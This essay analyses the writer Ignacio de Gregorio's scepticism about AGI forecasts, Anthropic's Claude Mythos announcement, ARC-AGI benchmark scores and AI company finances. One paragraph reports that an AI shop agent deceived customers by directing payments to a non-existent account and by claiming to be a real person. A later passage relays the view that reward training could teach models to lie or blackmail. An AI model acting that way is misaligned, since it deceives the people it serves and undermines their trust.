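# Ignacio de Gregorio's skepticism about AGI claims and AI hype

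## De Gregorio's newsletter and his replies to Altman and Amodei

Ignacio de Gregorio is a Spanish writer who publishes TheWhiteBox, a newsletter about artificial intelligence, about twice a week. He advertises it to "power users, tech executives, and investors". He doubts much of what AI companies say about how near they are to human-level AI and how dangerous their newest models are. He also uses those models heavily, and wrote in TheWhiteBox's *Honest Thoughts From a Vendor-free AI Analyst* (August 2026) that he would happily pay $400 a month for them. The claims he answers come largely from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic.

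TheWhiteBox began as TheTechOasis. The web addresses of its oldest posts still contain that name and an offer of help with crypto as well as AI. Almost everything since has been about AI. In early 2025 De Gregorio charged $9.99 a month for a basic subscription and $19.99 for the full, ad-free one. He also sells one-hour coaching calls at $249.99, which he describes as a discount on what he charges through expert networks (firms that rent out specialists' time). In April 2026 he announced The Imperative, an advisory firm for companies, and opened its free blog with a piece called "Diary of a Scared Executive".

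So he has a commercial interest too, and since he often explains what AI companies say by what they stand to gain, it is fair to ask what he stands to gain. People will pay him only if AI matters a great deal and they can't get the truth from the companies' press releases, so he has a reason to talk up AI and to talk down the press releases. The issue of TheWhiteBox that announced the advisory firm also predicted that businesses would move in large numbers to open-source models once the businesses became sophisticated enough, which is roughly what an advisory firm helps them do. None of this makes the prediction wrong. He called himself "vendor-free" in August 2026, which presumably means only that no AI company pays him.

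### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Researchers have no agreed test for it, which is a large part of why people can argue for years about whether it is close. Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than people.

The systems in dispute are large language models, which learn to predict text. De Gregorio describes their training in three stages. The model first imitates an enormous quantity of internet text, then a much smaller set of very good examples. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks by trial and error, and developers reward the successful attempts. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. In TheWhiteBox of 17 July 2025, he compared non-reasoning models to the fast, intuitive thinking described by Daniel Kahneman, and reasoning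 models to Kahneman's slow, deliberate thinking. An agent is a language model with access to data and tools, so it can do things like send an email or fill in a web form.

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scores. They bill by the token, a small unit of text or image, and they call running a finished model for its users inference. De Gregorio's best-known quarrel with Anthropic is about tokens and inference.

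### Altman's forecasts and the launch of ChatGPT Agent

A skeptic can object that a company leader's claim is false, that it is too vague to test, or that it serves the company's interest. These objections are independent, since a claim can be both true and self-serving, and a vague claim can't be shown to be false. De Gregorio tends to conflate them, so it helps to consider each one separately.

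Altman's essay "The Intelligence Age" came out in September 2024. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*, quoted the sentence that made the headlines, in which Altman called it "possible" that superintelligence would arrive within "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then would be early 2030, and five thousand would be 2038. Because Altman said only that this was possible and immediately added that it might take longer, no date would prove him wrong, so his prediction can be criticized as vague but not as false. TechSpot pointed out at the time that OpenAI was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion. That financial interest is a reason to discount Altman's confidence, though he could still have been right.

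Altman's later statements were bolder but not much easier to check. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. That claim is more substantial than "a few thousand days", since a company that knows how to build something should eventually produce it, but Altman could still choose the definition used to judge the product. In June 2025 he wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns, and Fortune (2025) took him to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. On that reading, researchers could investigate the claim. By July 2026 he was saying that we are in the singularity, the stage at which AI progress becomes self-reinforcing and too fast to predict.

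No publicly available reply by de Gregorio to these essays and remarks has turned up, but he publishes a lot, much of it for subscribers only, so he may have responded there. His publicly available replies concern products, which can be tried out.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025, and de Gregorio delayed that day's newsletter to include it. He expected the product to do well because OpenAI can reach so many people. But he called it "not that revolutionary" because two smaller companies, Manus and Genspark, already sold something similar.

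This doesn't show that OpenAI said anything false, because the company hadn't claimed a revolution. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* called the tool "a natural evolution" of two earlier products: Operator, which could click and type on web pages, and deep research, which could analyze and summarize information. Three days later, in TheWhiteBox's *Anti-Hype ChatGPT Agent Deep Dive*, de Gregorio described it as the child of the same two products. OpenAI also called it a powerful tool for complex tasks, which he didn't deny. He was objecting to the mood around the launch and the slogan that 2025 would be the year of agents.

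The deep dive is quite positive about the agent, despite having "anti-hype" in its title. Its first section, "Very Promising Results", lists successes that users had reported: a slide deck in Portuguese on the first prompt, an Excel file with formulas, and an early-retirement plan that took twenty minutes and was supposedly as good as an expert's. ("Or so they claim", de Gregorio added.) These were mostly examples that people had chosen to post on social media. Without a count of failures, they don't show how often the agent worked, which weakens his praise.

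He then explained how he thought the system worked, partly by inference from similar products. One model drafts a plan, and the system then works in a loop. It assesses the task's progress, uses a tool to take an action and passes the result to a critic model, which decides whether to continue, change the plan or stop. The user can interrupt, and the system should check with the user before doing anything sensitive, such as sending money.

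De Gregorio argued that OpenAI had tuned a model for this job by setting it long tasks and retraining it on the runs that succeeded. He thinks such training gives a model depth but makes it narrower, much as an engineer doing a doctorate becomes expert in one thing by spending years ignoring the rest. He concluded that AGI would most likely be a collection of many models, "not a God AGI".

If he was right about that, a good agent is weaker evidence for Altman's January claim than it looks, because an agent's skill at the browsing and spreadsheet tasks it was trained on is little evidence that it can do other jobs. Altman could still be right, since OpenAI could know how to build AGI and build it as a collection. De Gregorio writes that whether the agent would displace workers "depends on who you are", but the free part of the article ends there, and the rest of his answer is for paying subscribers.

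### Amodei, Anthropic and the Mythos announcement

De Gregorio is harsher on Anthropic. In the July 2025 issue he called himself "a professional Anthropic hater" and said that no other lab gave him the same "villain vibe". He was partly joking, and in the same item he called the company's coding tool, Claude Code, a magical experience. Still, he declared a bias, which is relevant when he guesses at Anthropic's motives. No reply has turned up to "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024) either, the essay that is Amodei's best-known statement of what AI could achieve. The available replies are to Anthropic's actions.

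One of them, in TheWhiteBox in July 2025, concerned an Anthropic experiment in which an AI agent ran a small shop. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, passed up an offer of $100 for some Irn-Bru (a Scottish soft drink), told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist and claimed to be a real person. Anthropic said that more training could solve many of these problems. De Gregorio replied that this claim was more a matter of faith. His criticism that the claim is vague is reasonable, since it included no date and no result that would count against it, though it might still have been true.

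The larger quarrel began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and said the model was so good at finding security holes in software that it would not be released to the public. Selected customers could use it for $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. De Gregorio advised "a very healthy dose of skepticism" in TheWhiteBox on 9 April and made all the charges at once, except vagueness.

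De Gregorio conceded that Mythos was "definitely more capable" at cybersecurity than earlier models and broke into widely used software far more often. He also thought that, if the risks were real, Anthropic was right to wait until the affected companies had patched their products. But he thought the company had very likely exaggerated the danger, citing a test by outside researchers. They isolated the code relevant to the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap, openly available models, which recovered much of the same analysis.

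The test's weakness is that it isolated the relevant code in advance. Finding those few lines is a good part of the work of hunting for a flaw in a large program. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, saw the same limit and reached a similar verdict. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he wrote that open models could do a fair amount of what Mythos did "in a simplified preparation", and that Mythos was more sophisticated, though perhaps not by as much as the coverage implied. De Gregorio concluded from the test that much of the risk was already out in the world, which is a more careful claim than his tone would suggest.

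His own explanation for the limited release was that Mythos was too expensive to run. He started from a rumor that the model had ten trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which would take up about 10 terabytes of memory. One of Nvidia's large AI servers has 21 terabytes, which leaves 11 for the working memory of users' conversations, enough for about 200 long conversations at 50 gigabytes each. Speed lowers the limit further, he argued. De Gregorio assumed that users won't tolerate fewer than 100 tokens per second, and at that speed such a server can handle only about 120 users of DeepSeek R1, a model he estimated to be a twentieth of the size. For Mythos he guessed ten users, who would bring in "hundreds of dollars per hour", which he considered too little for a machine that costs $3 million.

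But ten users at 100 tokens per second would generate 3.6 million tokens an hour, which would bring in $450 at $125 per million. The server would earn back its price in a little over nine months, leaving out electricity, buildings, idle hours and the cost of developing the model, as well as what customers pay for input. At the $25 that Anthropic charged for output from its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, it would take almost four years. His rough figures are decent evidence that Anthropic could not offer Mythos to everyone at the old price, but not that it couldn't sell Mythos at all. De Gregorio said that serving such models would take new hardware or "a historic price hike", and the price he had just reported was five times the old one.

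De Gregorio also saw a financial motive. Anthropic was heading for a stock-market listing that year and needed to keep up its momentum, so he judged the announcement "closer to a marketing stunt" than to a safety measure. By his account, Anthropic had put at least $10 billion into a model it couldn't serve and needed something to show its investors. The motive is plausible, but he offered no other evidence of intent, and a company with a listing to promote can also have a dangerous model.

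Three weeks later he went further, declaring at the top of an issue that the concerns about Mythos were "fully disproven". The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found that OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in two of ten attempts. Only Mythos had completed it before. GPT-5.5 also solved a reverse-engineering problem that had taken a human expert about 12 hours, doing so in under 11 minutes for $1.73. De Gregorio pointed out that OpenAI had released the model and that, as far as he knew, no catastrophe had followed. He recalled that OpenAI had once thought GPT-2, which is weak by today's standards, too dangerous to release, and he told readers to stop taking seriously companies that are "incentivized to scare you".

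The institute's result shows that Mythos was not unique, which counts against the way Anthropic presented it. It doesn't show that the ability was harmless, and if anything it is worse that two companies have it than one. A few days without incident after a release prove little. De Gregorio noted that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the test didn't settle whether the real danger was large or small. Later in the same issue, he cited this same test as a sign of how good AI could be at security work and welcomed a new Anthropic product that scans companies' code for vulnerabilities, a skill that attackers can use too.

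De Gregorio distrusts the use of danger as a selling point, but he takes some of the dangers of AI seriously. In the same issue, he explained at length why OpenAI's models had started to talk about goblins. OpenAI had rewarded a playful, "nerdy" style in training, the words "goblin" and "gremlin" happened to occur in answers that scored well, and the habit grew. He argued that developers have little control over what a model picks up this way, and that the same mechanism could teach it to lie or to blackmail.

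De Gregorio had predicted that models of this size would stay with business customers until a new generation of servers arrived, at the end of 2026 at the earliest. About two months after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, along with a public version called Claude Fable 5. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus took this as a sign that the danger had been oversold, since the company had "tacked some guardrails on" and now anyone could use the model for the right price. The timing also counts against de Gregorio's theory that cost had held the model back, because Anthropic did not need to wait for the new servers.

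The guardrails matter more than Marcus acknowledges, though. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 either refuses requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry or hands them to a less capable model. The public therefore got a Mythos-class model without free use of the skill that Anthropic had called dangerous in April. This fits Anthropic's original account reasonably well, but it would also make sense if the company had exaggerated in April and needed a respectable way to back down, so the release alone doesn't show which is true.

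Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development in September and November 2026, after all of these posts, and no reply from de Gregorio has turned up. De Gregorio's April argument would need some changes to apply to these calls. A frightening product announcement can raise a company's valuation with little downside, but rules that delay the company's own next model also hurt the company. To argue that Amodei's calls were self-interested, de Gregorio would have to show that such rules hurt the company's rivals more.

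## What he would count as AGI, and why benchmark scores do not settle it

To judge whether OpenAI knows how to build AGI, we need some idea of what would count as AGI. De Gregorio's publicly available posts give two requirements rather than a checklist. The first is that a system meet his definition of intelligence, which he has used since 2024. The second, which he came to stress more, is that a system keep learning after its developers have finished training it.

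### Intelligence as coping with the unfamiliar

De Gregorio defined intelligence as "what you use when you don't know what to do" in *Is AI Truly Intelligent?*, an article from about July 2024. He meant the thinking people do when memory, knowledge and experience don't supply the answer. By April 2025 he was calling this the Jean Piaget test, after the Swiss psychologist who studied how children's thinking develops.

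The definition explains why exam results don't impress him. By mid-2024 language models had passed the bar exam and the SAT, and they looked smarter than most people on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark. De Gregorio objected that a model with enough knowledge can memorize its way through most of these tests. By his estimate, Meta trained its Llama models on about 30 terabytes of text, and one of the smaller ones takes up 16 gigabytes, almost 2,000 times less, so it must have learned patterns rather than stored the text word for word. But he thinks a model can also memorize a pattern of reasoning, then repeat a chain of steps that appeared hundreds of times in its training data. A few weeks later he called the leading models "pretty dumb" and accused people of confusing memorization with reasoning.

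This is a very broad use of "memorize". A student who applies a learned method of proof to a new theorem is also reusing a remembered pattern, and de Gregorio concedes that most people get through most of life this way. If a critic can attribute any success to patterns learned earlier, no success could show that a model is intelligent. De Gregorio's definition would be about as hard to test as Altman's "few thousand days". To avoid that, he needs problems designed to be unfamiliar and chosen before anyone knows how the models will do.

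He also had doubts about how tests are marked. Most math benchmarks check only the final number, which a model can reach through a bad argument. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) instead used human experts to grade models' full proofs for the 2025 USA Math Olympiad. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as top human competitors when only the answer counted, but its proofs got about a quarter of the marks. The other models got less than 5%. De Gregorio was apparently referring to this paper when he wrote in *The Anatomy of the AI Mind* (April 2025) that new research had "exposed the intelligence issues" of the leading models.

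The point about marking is sound and still applies to any test that checks only answers. But the result no longer supports the claim that models can't reason. About four months later, in July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, with written proofs.

### OpenAI's o3 and the ARC-AGI puzzles

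The test de Gregorio trusted most in 2024 was ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids of colored squares. A hidden rule, such as filling in every closed shape or sliding every block to the edge, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule from these examples and draw the correct output for a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old answers is little help.

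In mid-2024 de Gregorio reported that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, solved 9% of these puzzles, while people averaged 80% without much practice. He concluded that the leading models "crumble like wet paper" when given something new.

That evidence held only until December, when ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7%. The preview scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, above the human average that de Gregorio had given. If ARC-AGI measures the ability to cope with the unfamiliar, the preview had a good deal of that ability.

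Critics hesitated for several reasons, one of which was that OpenAI had trained the preview on ARC-AGI's public puzzles. Marcus objected in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread* that the comparison with people was unfair because they don't need hundreds of practice examples, and that OpenAI's launch video hadn't made the training clear. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) that a solver is not supposed to need much training specific to the puzzles in general or to each one.

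Training on the public puzzles could not have given o3 the answers, because the puzzles used for scoring have different rules. But it could have taught the model the format and the common kinds of rule. Nobody outside OpenAI could say how much that helped, because ARC Prize had not tested a version without the training.

The amount of computation o3 used also affects what its score means. For the 87.5% result, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 137 pages of text per attempt. Many of the puzzles take a child a few minutes. Mitchell considers it important that an intelligent system solve new problems with little computation, and o3 did badly by that standard. ARC Prize said the scores weren't just the result of brute force, and the cheaper 75.7% run stayed under its $10,000 limit. But o3 still couldn't win the competition's $600,000 grand prize, which required a score of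 85%, code that anyone could inspect, and a program that could finish within 12 hours on the competition's servers.

Scores also depend on the choice of test. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% on the original puzzles at its medium setting, but only about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format. A reader could think o3 had caught up with people at unfamiliar problems or had hardly started, depending on whether they saw only the 87.5% or only the 3%. Chollet had warned in January 2025 against reading too much into the first test. In his view, passing it shows that a system has some ability to handle new problems, but not how close the system is to a person.

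In TheWhiteBox's *Thoughts on o3 and o4-mini* (April 2025), De Gregorio answered "Of course not" to people such as the economist Tyler Cowen, who thought that o3 was AGI. He warned readers that the released model was far smaller than the one that had done so well on ARC-AGI, and that OpenAI had said little about the difference. This warning is his most useful contribution to the o3 argument, since a customer could easily have credited the product with another model's score. He also wrote that benchmark results are "half the story" and mostly "gamed", and he complained that OpenAI had compared o3 only with its own earlier models.

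He discussed cost at length in that article, but as advice for buyers. On a coding benchmark, two setups built on o3 beat Google's model by 10% and 6% while costing 6 and 18 times as much. He did not mention the 1,024 attempts or the training on public puzzles, the two facts that most weaken the ARC-AGI result.

The omission matters because he went on to write that models fail the Piaget test and that he had "yet to see a single example" of AI working well in situations it had not seen before. The December result looks like such an example. He could have answered that o3's training had made the puzzles familiar, which is close to Marcus's argument, but he didn't, so his article mentions the strongest evidence against his claim without answering it.

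He pointed instead to simple mistakes by the new models. They were still unreliable at subtracting 9.8 from 9.11 (they might answer 0.31 instead of −0.69), counting the r's in "strawberry" and counting the fingers on a hand. De Gregorio knew that a calculator would fix the arithmetic, but he thought it inconsistent to call a system as smart as a human and then excuse it for failing at things almost any human can do.

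That is a fair reply to someone who says that AI has surpassed people at everything. It's weaker against a claim of AGI in the usual sense, which covers most intellectual tasks and so allows some odd gaps. The spelling mistake happens because a language model receives words as tokens and doesn't see the individual letters. De Gregorio makes a stronger point near the end of the article, where he suggests that these systems might be a new type of intelligence, different from ours. If so, the human tasks they fail and the human exams they pass are both poor guides to what else they can do.

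### Learning after training

In June 2025 TheWhiteBox covered Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the same puzzles, 41% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2. De Gregorio thought 41% far more impressive than 70% on a benchmark whose answers most models had already seen. He wrote that if a model solved ARC-AGI, it would be "more or less guaranteed that memorization has not played a crucial part", and people could begin to discuss whether the model was intelligent. For the moment, he thought AI was "more useful than it is intelligent".

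The same issue was mainly about his other requirement, that a model keep learning from experience. After developers release a model, its parameters stay fixed, whatever its users tell it. De Gregorio asked readers to imagine being betrayed by a friend and learning nothing from it, so that the friend could do it again every day. In his view, "memory" features don't solve this, because they save a note and add it to the text the model reads next time without changing the model itself. He had made much the same argument in 2024, when he called a model's inability to learn from new experience a poor sign for the path to AGI.

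De Gregorio was excited about a possible remedy called SEAL, from researchers at MIT. When a SEAL model meets new material, it writes its own training examples and trains a small add-on with them. The researchers check which attempts worked and use those to make the model better at teaching itself. On a selection of ARC puzzles, a very small Llama model improved from 0% to 72.5% with this method. A version that had not learned how to teach itself scored 20%. De Gregorio called the result proof that the model could adapt.

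The result also counts against his own faith in the benchmark. He described the Llama model as "very dumb" by modern standards, and it was still dumb at nearly everything else after SEAL trained it to solve these puzzles. Its score of 72.5% suggests that a system can adapt well to one kind of problem without being generally intelligent, though the test used only a selection of puzzles and the score doesn't amount to solving ARC-AGI. Solving the puzzles may rule out memorization but still leave open most of the question of whether a system is generally intelligent.

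In October 2025 de Gregorio had a chance to compare his criteria with a much more detailed list. Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio, Marcus and others had published *A Definition of AGI*, which defines it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divided this into ten abilities, each worth 10%:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
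- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

"A Definition of AGI" puts GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57% (de Gregorio gave 58%). GPT-5 did best on knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing, and scored zero on storing long-term memories.

De Gregorio discussed the paper in TheWhiteBox and called it probably the most thorough attempt at a definition so far. He didn't dispute the ten abilities or their equal weights. He thought its main finding, that models can't keep learning, was already well known, and focused on why the problem is hard. Retraining a model repeatedly is very expensive, and each round can make it forget things it used to know, without anyone noticing until a user runs into the gap. People forget things too, he wrote, but they don't forget how to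 walk or read. He called continual learning without this kind of forgetting "one of the key open questions in AI".

De Gregorio's criteria match the paper's less closely than his friendly tone suggests. His first requirement, coping with the unfamiliar, corresponds roughly to on-the-spot reasoning in the paper, and his second, learning after training, to long-term memory storage. Together these account for 20% of the paper's score, and Hendrycks and his co-authors let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A model could therefore score 80% while completely lacking both abilities that de Gregorio requires, and much of that score could come from the knowledge and exam skills he discounts.

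Both approaches have merit. An average helps measure progress, but an adult who could form no new memories would struggle in almost any job, and losing 10 points out of 100 hardly reflects that. Yet some people with amnesia can't form lasting memories and still reason well, so continual learning seems more important for doing a person's work than for being intelligent. Good notes could also partly make up for a lack of continual learning. De Gregorio is right that a note in a prompt doesn't change the model, but an employer may not care where the knowledge is kept, as long as the system uses it and the notes don't become too long to handle.

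### The scores of 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In a June 2025 article, de Gregorio cited Gemini's 4.9% on that test as a reminder of how unintelligent the models were. By the standard he set in that article, memorization is unlikely to have played a crucial part in Astra's score.

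He could still point out that developers had all that time to train on similar puzzles, but results on the next version of the benchmark make that objection harder to maintain. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with interactive environments, like small video games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Practice on similar games may have helped, but the old claim that models fail as soon as they meet something new is no longer tenable.

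The gap between 70.3% and 100% does support one of his general complaints. The model was the same in both runs, so the change of setup accounted for almost 30 points. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, ahead of OpenAI's model. Someone who saw a headline with only the 100% would think OpenAI's model was ahead. Buyers still need to ask which model was tested, with what help and at what cost, just as they did with o3.

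His argument about continual learning also still holds, because it never depended on low scores. A model can work out the rules of a game as it plays and lose them when the session ends. De Gregorio called this "learning on-the-go" in 2024 and did not count it as real learning. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules, but not whether it retains them after the session.

No statement of his criteria from 2026 has turned up, so it's hard to know whether he still thinks AI fails the Piaget test, but his tone has changed. In January 2026 TheWhiteBox announced "AI's leap into genuine scientific discovery", which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI can't handle what it hasn't seen before. The change had begun by April 2025, when he accepted that AI could "connect the dots" between subjects in ways that people had missed, though only where it already had the underlying knowledge.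 Human scientists need underlying knowledge too, so that restriction doesn't separate them from AI as clearly as he hoped.

The most durable objection may be one that he made in passing in the o3 article and didn't apply to benchmarks. He explained that developers had managed reinforcement learning only for tasks such as math and coding, where a computer can check the answer, and that reasoning models struggled elsewhere. Benchmarks, including ARC-AGI, have the same limitation because scoring them requires answers to check against. They therefore tend to test the kind of task that models learn most easily, and even a perfect score doesn't show how well a model would do at work whose quality is a matter of judgment.

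## Why he says AI is costly and not ready for the most valuable work

In *My Honest & Sober Opinion on AI*, published in TheWhiteBox on 17 May 2026, de Gregorio argued that AI companies charge too little to cover all their costs and that AI isn't ready for "the most meaningful, economically valuable tasks". The article previewed a keynote he was about to give to Spanish executives.

### How a chip earns money

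Providers bill by the token, so the revenue from a chip depends on its throughput, the total number of tokens it produces per second for all its users. To produce a token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and one read can serve many users at once, so adding users raises throughput. But it also slows each step, which lowers interactivity, the number of tokens per second that one user receives.

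De Gregorio argues that providers can't run their chips at the most productive end of this trade-off. He considers the leading models nearly interchangeable, so customers who find one slow will switch to another. Providers therefore put fewer users on each chip than it could handle, even though the chips are expensive and lose value quickly. He compares this to buying a Ferrari and driving it only through downtown Tallahassee.

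One solution is to charge more for speed. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor both charged six times the usual price for tokens that arrived 2.5 times faster, and customers paid it. De Gregorio cites these figures but doesn't work out their effect on revenue per chip, which is the number of users, times the tokens per second each one receives, times the price per token. By that formula, a premium user brings in 15 times as much as a standard one (2.5 × 6).

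In a hypothetical example, a standard user receives 40 tokens per second at $10 per million, or $1.44 an hour. A premium user receives 100 per second at $60 per million, or $21.60 an hour. Sixty standard users bring in $86.40 an hour, and so do four premium users, although the chip then produces 400 tokens per second instead of 2,400. If the chip can serve a fifth premium user at the same speed, the provider earns more than it would from the sixty standard users while producing fewer tokens in total.

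This weakens his argument somewhat. Low throughput means low revenue only if the price per token stays the same, and some customers will pay much more for speed. Providers also lose no revenue by giving up slow tokens that nobody would have bought. But he doesn't estimate how many customers will pay the premium, and the standard service still has the problem he describes.

The other way to lower the cost is different hardware. Cerebras chips read memory very fast, which suits them to serving a few users quickly. But de Gregorio wrote that a $50,000 Nvidia chip is better for training than a $1 million Cerebras chip. He expects providers to combine the two types, using Nvidia-style chips to process the prompt and specialized ones to generate the answer. If that works, some of today's high cost is temporary.

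### What each user costs

With ordinary software, an extra user costs the seller almost nothing. De Gregorio's example is HubSpot, a marketing software company whose costs barely change when a customer adds an account for another employee. But an AI provider has to generate new tokens for every user, and people use more tokens as they find the product more useful. Customers on flat subscriptions don't see this cost, and he believes AI companies lose money on most of those subscriptions.

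His evidence was that, by Anthropic's account, an average developer costs up to $13 a day, or about $260 for a month of 20 working days. But Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives $13 as the average bill per active day for business customers who pay by the token, which is the customer's cost and not Anthropic's. If Anthropic kept 70% of that as gross margin (the revenue left after the cost of serving users), usage billed at $260 would cost it about $78 to provide, which a $200 subscription would cover but a $20 one wouldn't.

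He gave better evidence in June, in TheWhiteBox's *Why the Future of AI is Concerning*. Someone who used the whole allowance of a $200 ChatGPT subscription would have paid $14,000 for the same tokens at OpenAI's per-token prices. De Gregorio noted that this is revenue OpenAI gives up, not what it spends. At the 50% gross margin he assumed for these companies, serving that customer would still cost $7,000. OpenAI must lose heavily on such customers, though it could still profit from subscriptions overall if most subscribers use far less.

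The $13 daily figure does support his broader claim that AI is becoming more expensive for customers. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gave an average of $6 a day and $50 to $60 a month. The newer monthly range is $150 to $250. The monthly bill grew faster than the daily one, which suggests developers were using the tool on more days as well as more heavily. Higher bills are a problem for a company's budget, but heavier use is also what one would expect if developers found the tool useful.

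### Whether AI companies make money

In May de Gregorio wrote that "nothing about AI is profitable these days". He knew that AI companies quoted high gross margins, some reaching 90%. Two weeks earlier, in TheWhiteBox's *A Final Answer*, he had passed on an estimate that Anthropic's margin on inference had risen from 38% to over 70%. But he objected that gross margins leave out research, salaries and the money needed to buy hardware.

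By late July he had published TheWhiteBox's *AI Is Profitable*, where he begins by admitting that he used to say AI couldn't make money and would be wrong to keep thinking so. He had changed his mind, but less than the title suggests. He now said that providers can easily add a margin to each token and that their difficulty is cash flow. He still thought that AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic were "incapable of making money" until someone showed otherwise. Only paying subscribers can read his explanation of what had changed.

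His distinction between profit and cash is correct, but his illustration of it is confused. He imagined someone paying $100,000 for a lemonade stand that takes in $80,000 a year and costs $79,000 to run, so it would take 100 years to earn back its price. The machines make up 70% of that price and wear out every six years, so the owner must also spend $70,000 replacing them. Accountants would spread that cost over the six years, at almost $12,000 a year. If the $79,000 already includes it, he has counted the machines twice. If not, the stand loses more than $10,000 a year. His better point is that AI companies keep buying the equivalent of new stands, and have to pay for them long before the old ones have earned back their price.

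That problem is most obvious for companies that own data centers. Anthropic had mostly rented. De Gregorio estimated that in one deal, Anthropic paid SpaceX about $8 per chip per hour. Because rent is an operating cost, any operating profit Anthropic reports is what remains after paying for the hardware it rented.

Anthropic did report an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, according to its stock-market filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). De Gregorio's May statement was therefore wrong about Anthropic for the quarter in which he made it, although the company had not yet published those numbers. He would have been right a few months earlier. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, compared with $2.08 in the second quarter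 of 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

The cash figures were also better than he expected. In June de Gregorio had written that without new money from investors the labs would die, "probably in a few months". That was badly wrong for Anthropic, whose operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, while it spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that "Anthropic is profitable" and pointed out that it still had $131 billion on hand, having raised $141 billion.

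Anthropic's third-quarter results gave his argument more support. Revenue reached $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but the company had an operating loss of $567 million. It mainly blamed computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. According to Nolan, it also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for an employee donation program. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss alone is weak evidence that Anthropic can't make money.

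Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes those charges and pay in shares, is better evidence for de Gregorio. It fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the expensive computing. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million. He had warned that competition from cheap Chinese models would force prices down. But he had also told readers in May that AI companies would get customers hooked and then raise prices, which is hard to do while rivals are undercutting them.

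Anthropic has also promised to spend much more. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) put the total at $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due within 12 months. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion in a year. It has ample reserves for the coming year, but its revenue has to keep growing. Tully found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of the $630 billion in its main computing contracts, even if it doesn't need the capacity.

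This makes de Gregorio's June argument about the quality of revenue his most important financial one. He suspected that many companies were only trying AI out, and thought some had spent freely because they measured productivity by how many tokens each employee used. Uber used up its annual AI budget within months, then limited spending to $1,500 per user per month. If other large customers also limit spending, Anthropic's revenue could level off while its costs keep rising. De Gregorio admitted that this was partly a hunch and that he had no figures on how many customers stay. Anthropic's growth did slow, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which is still very fast for three months.

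Anthropic's results also don't represent the whole industry. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that OpenAI had lost money developing and running GPT-5, though the model may still have been a good investment if it helped to produce a more profitable successor. The economist Torsten Slok said in Fortune (2026) that investors, not customers, were paying for the profits of the AI boom, because chipmakers and other suppliers earn high margins from companies that lose money and have to raise more. De Gregorio had made a similar point in May, estimating that almost a trillion dollars of the planned construction would depend on risky debt.

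### Which work AI is ready for

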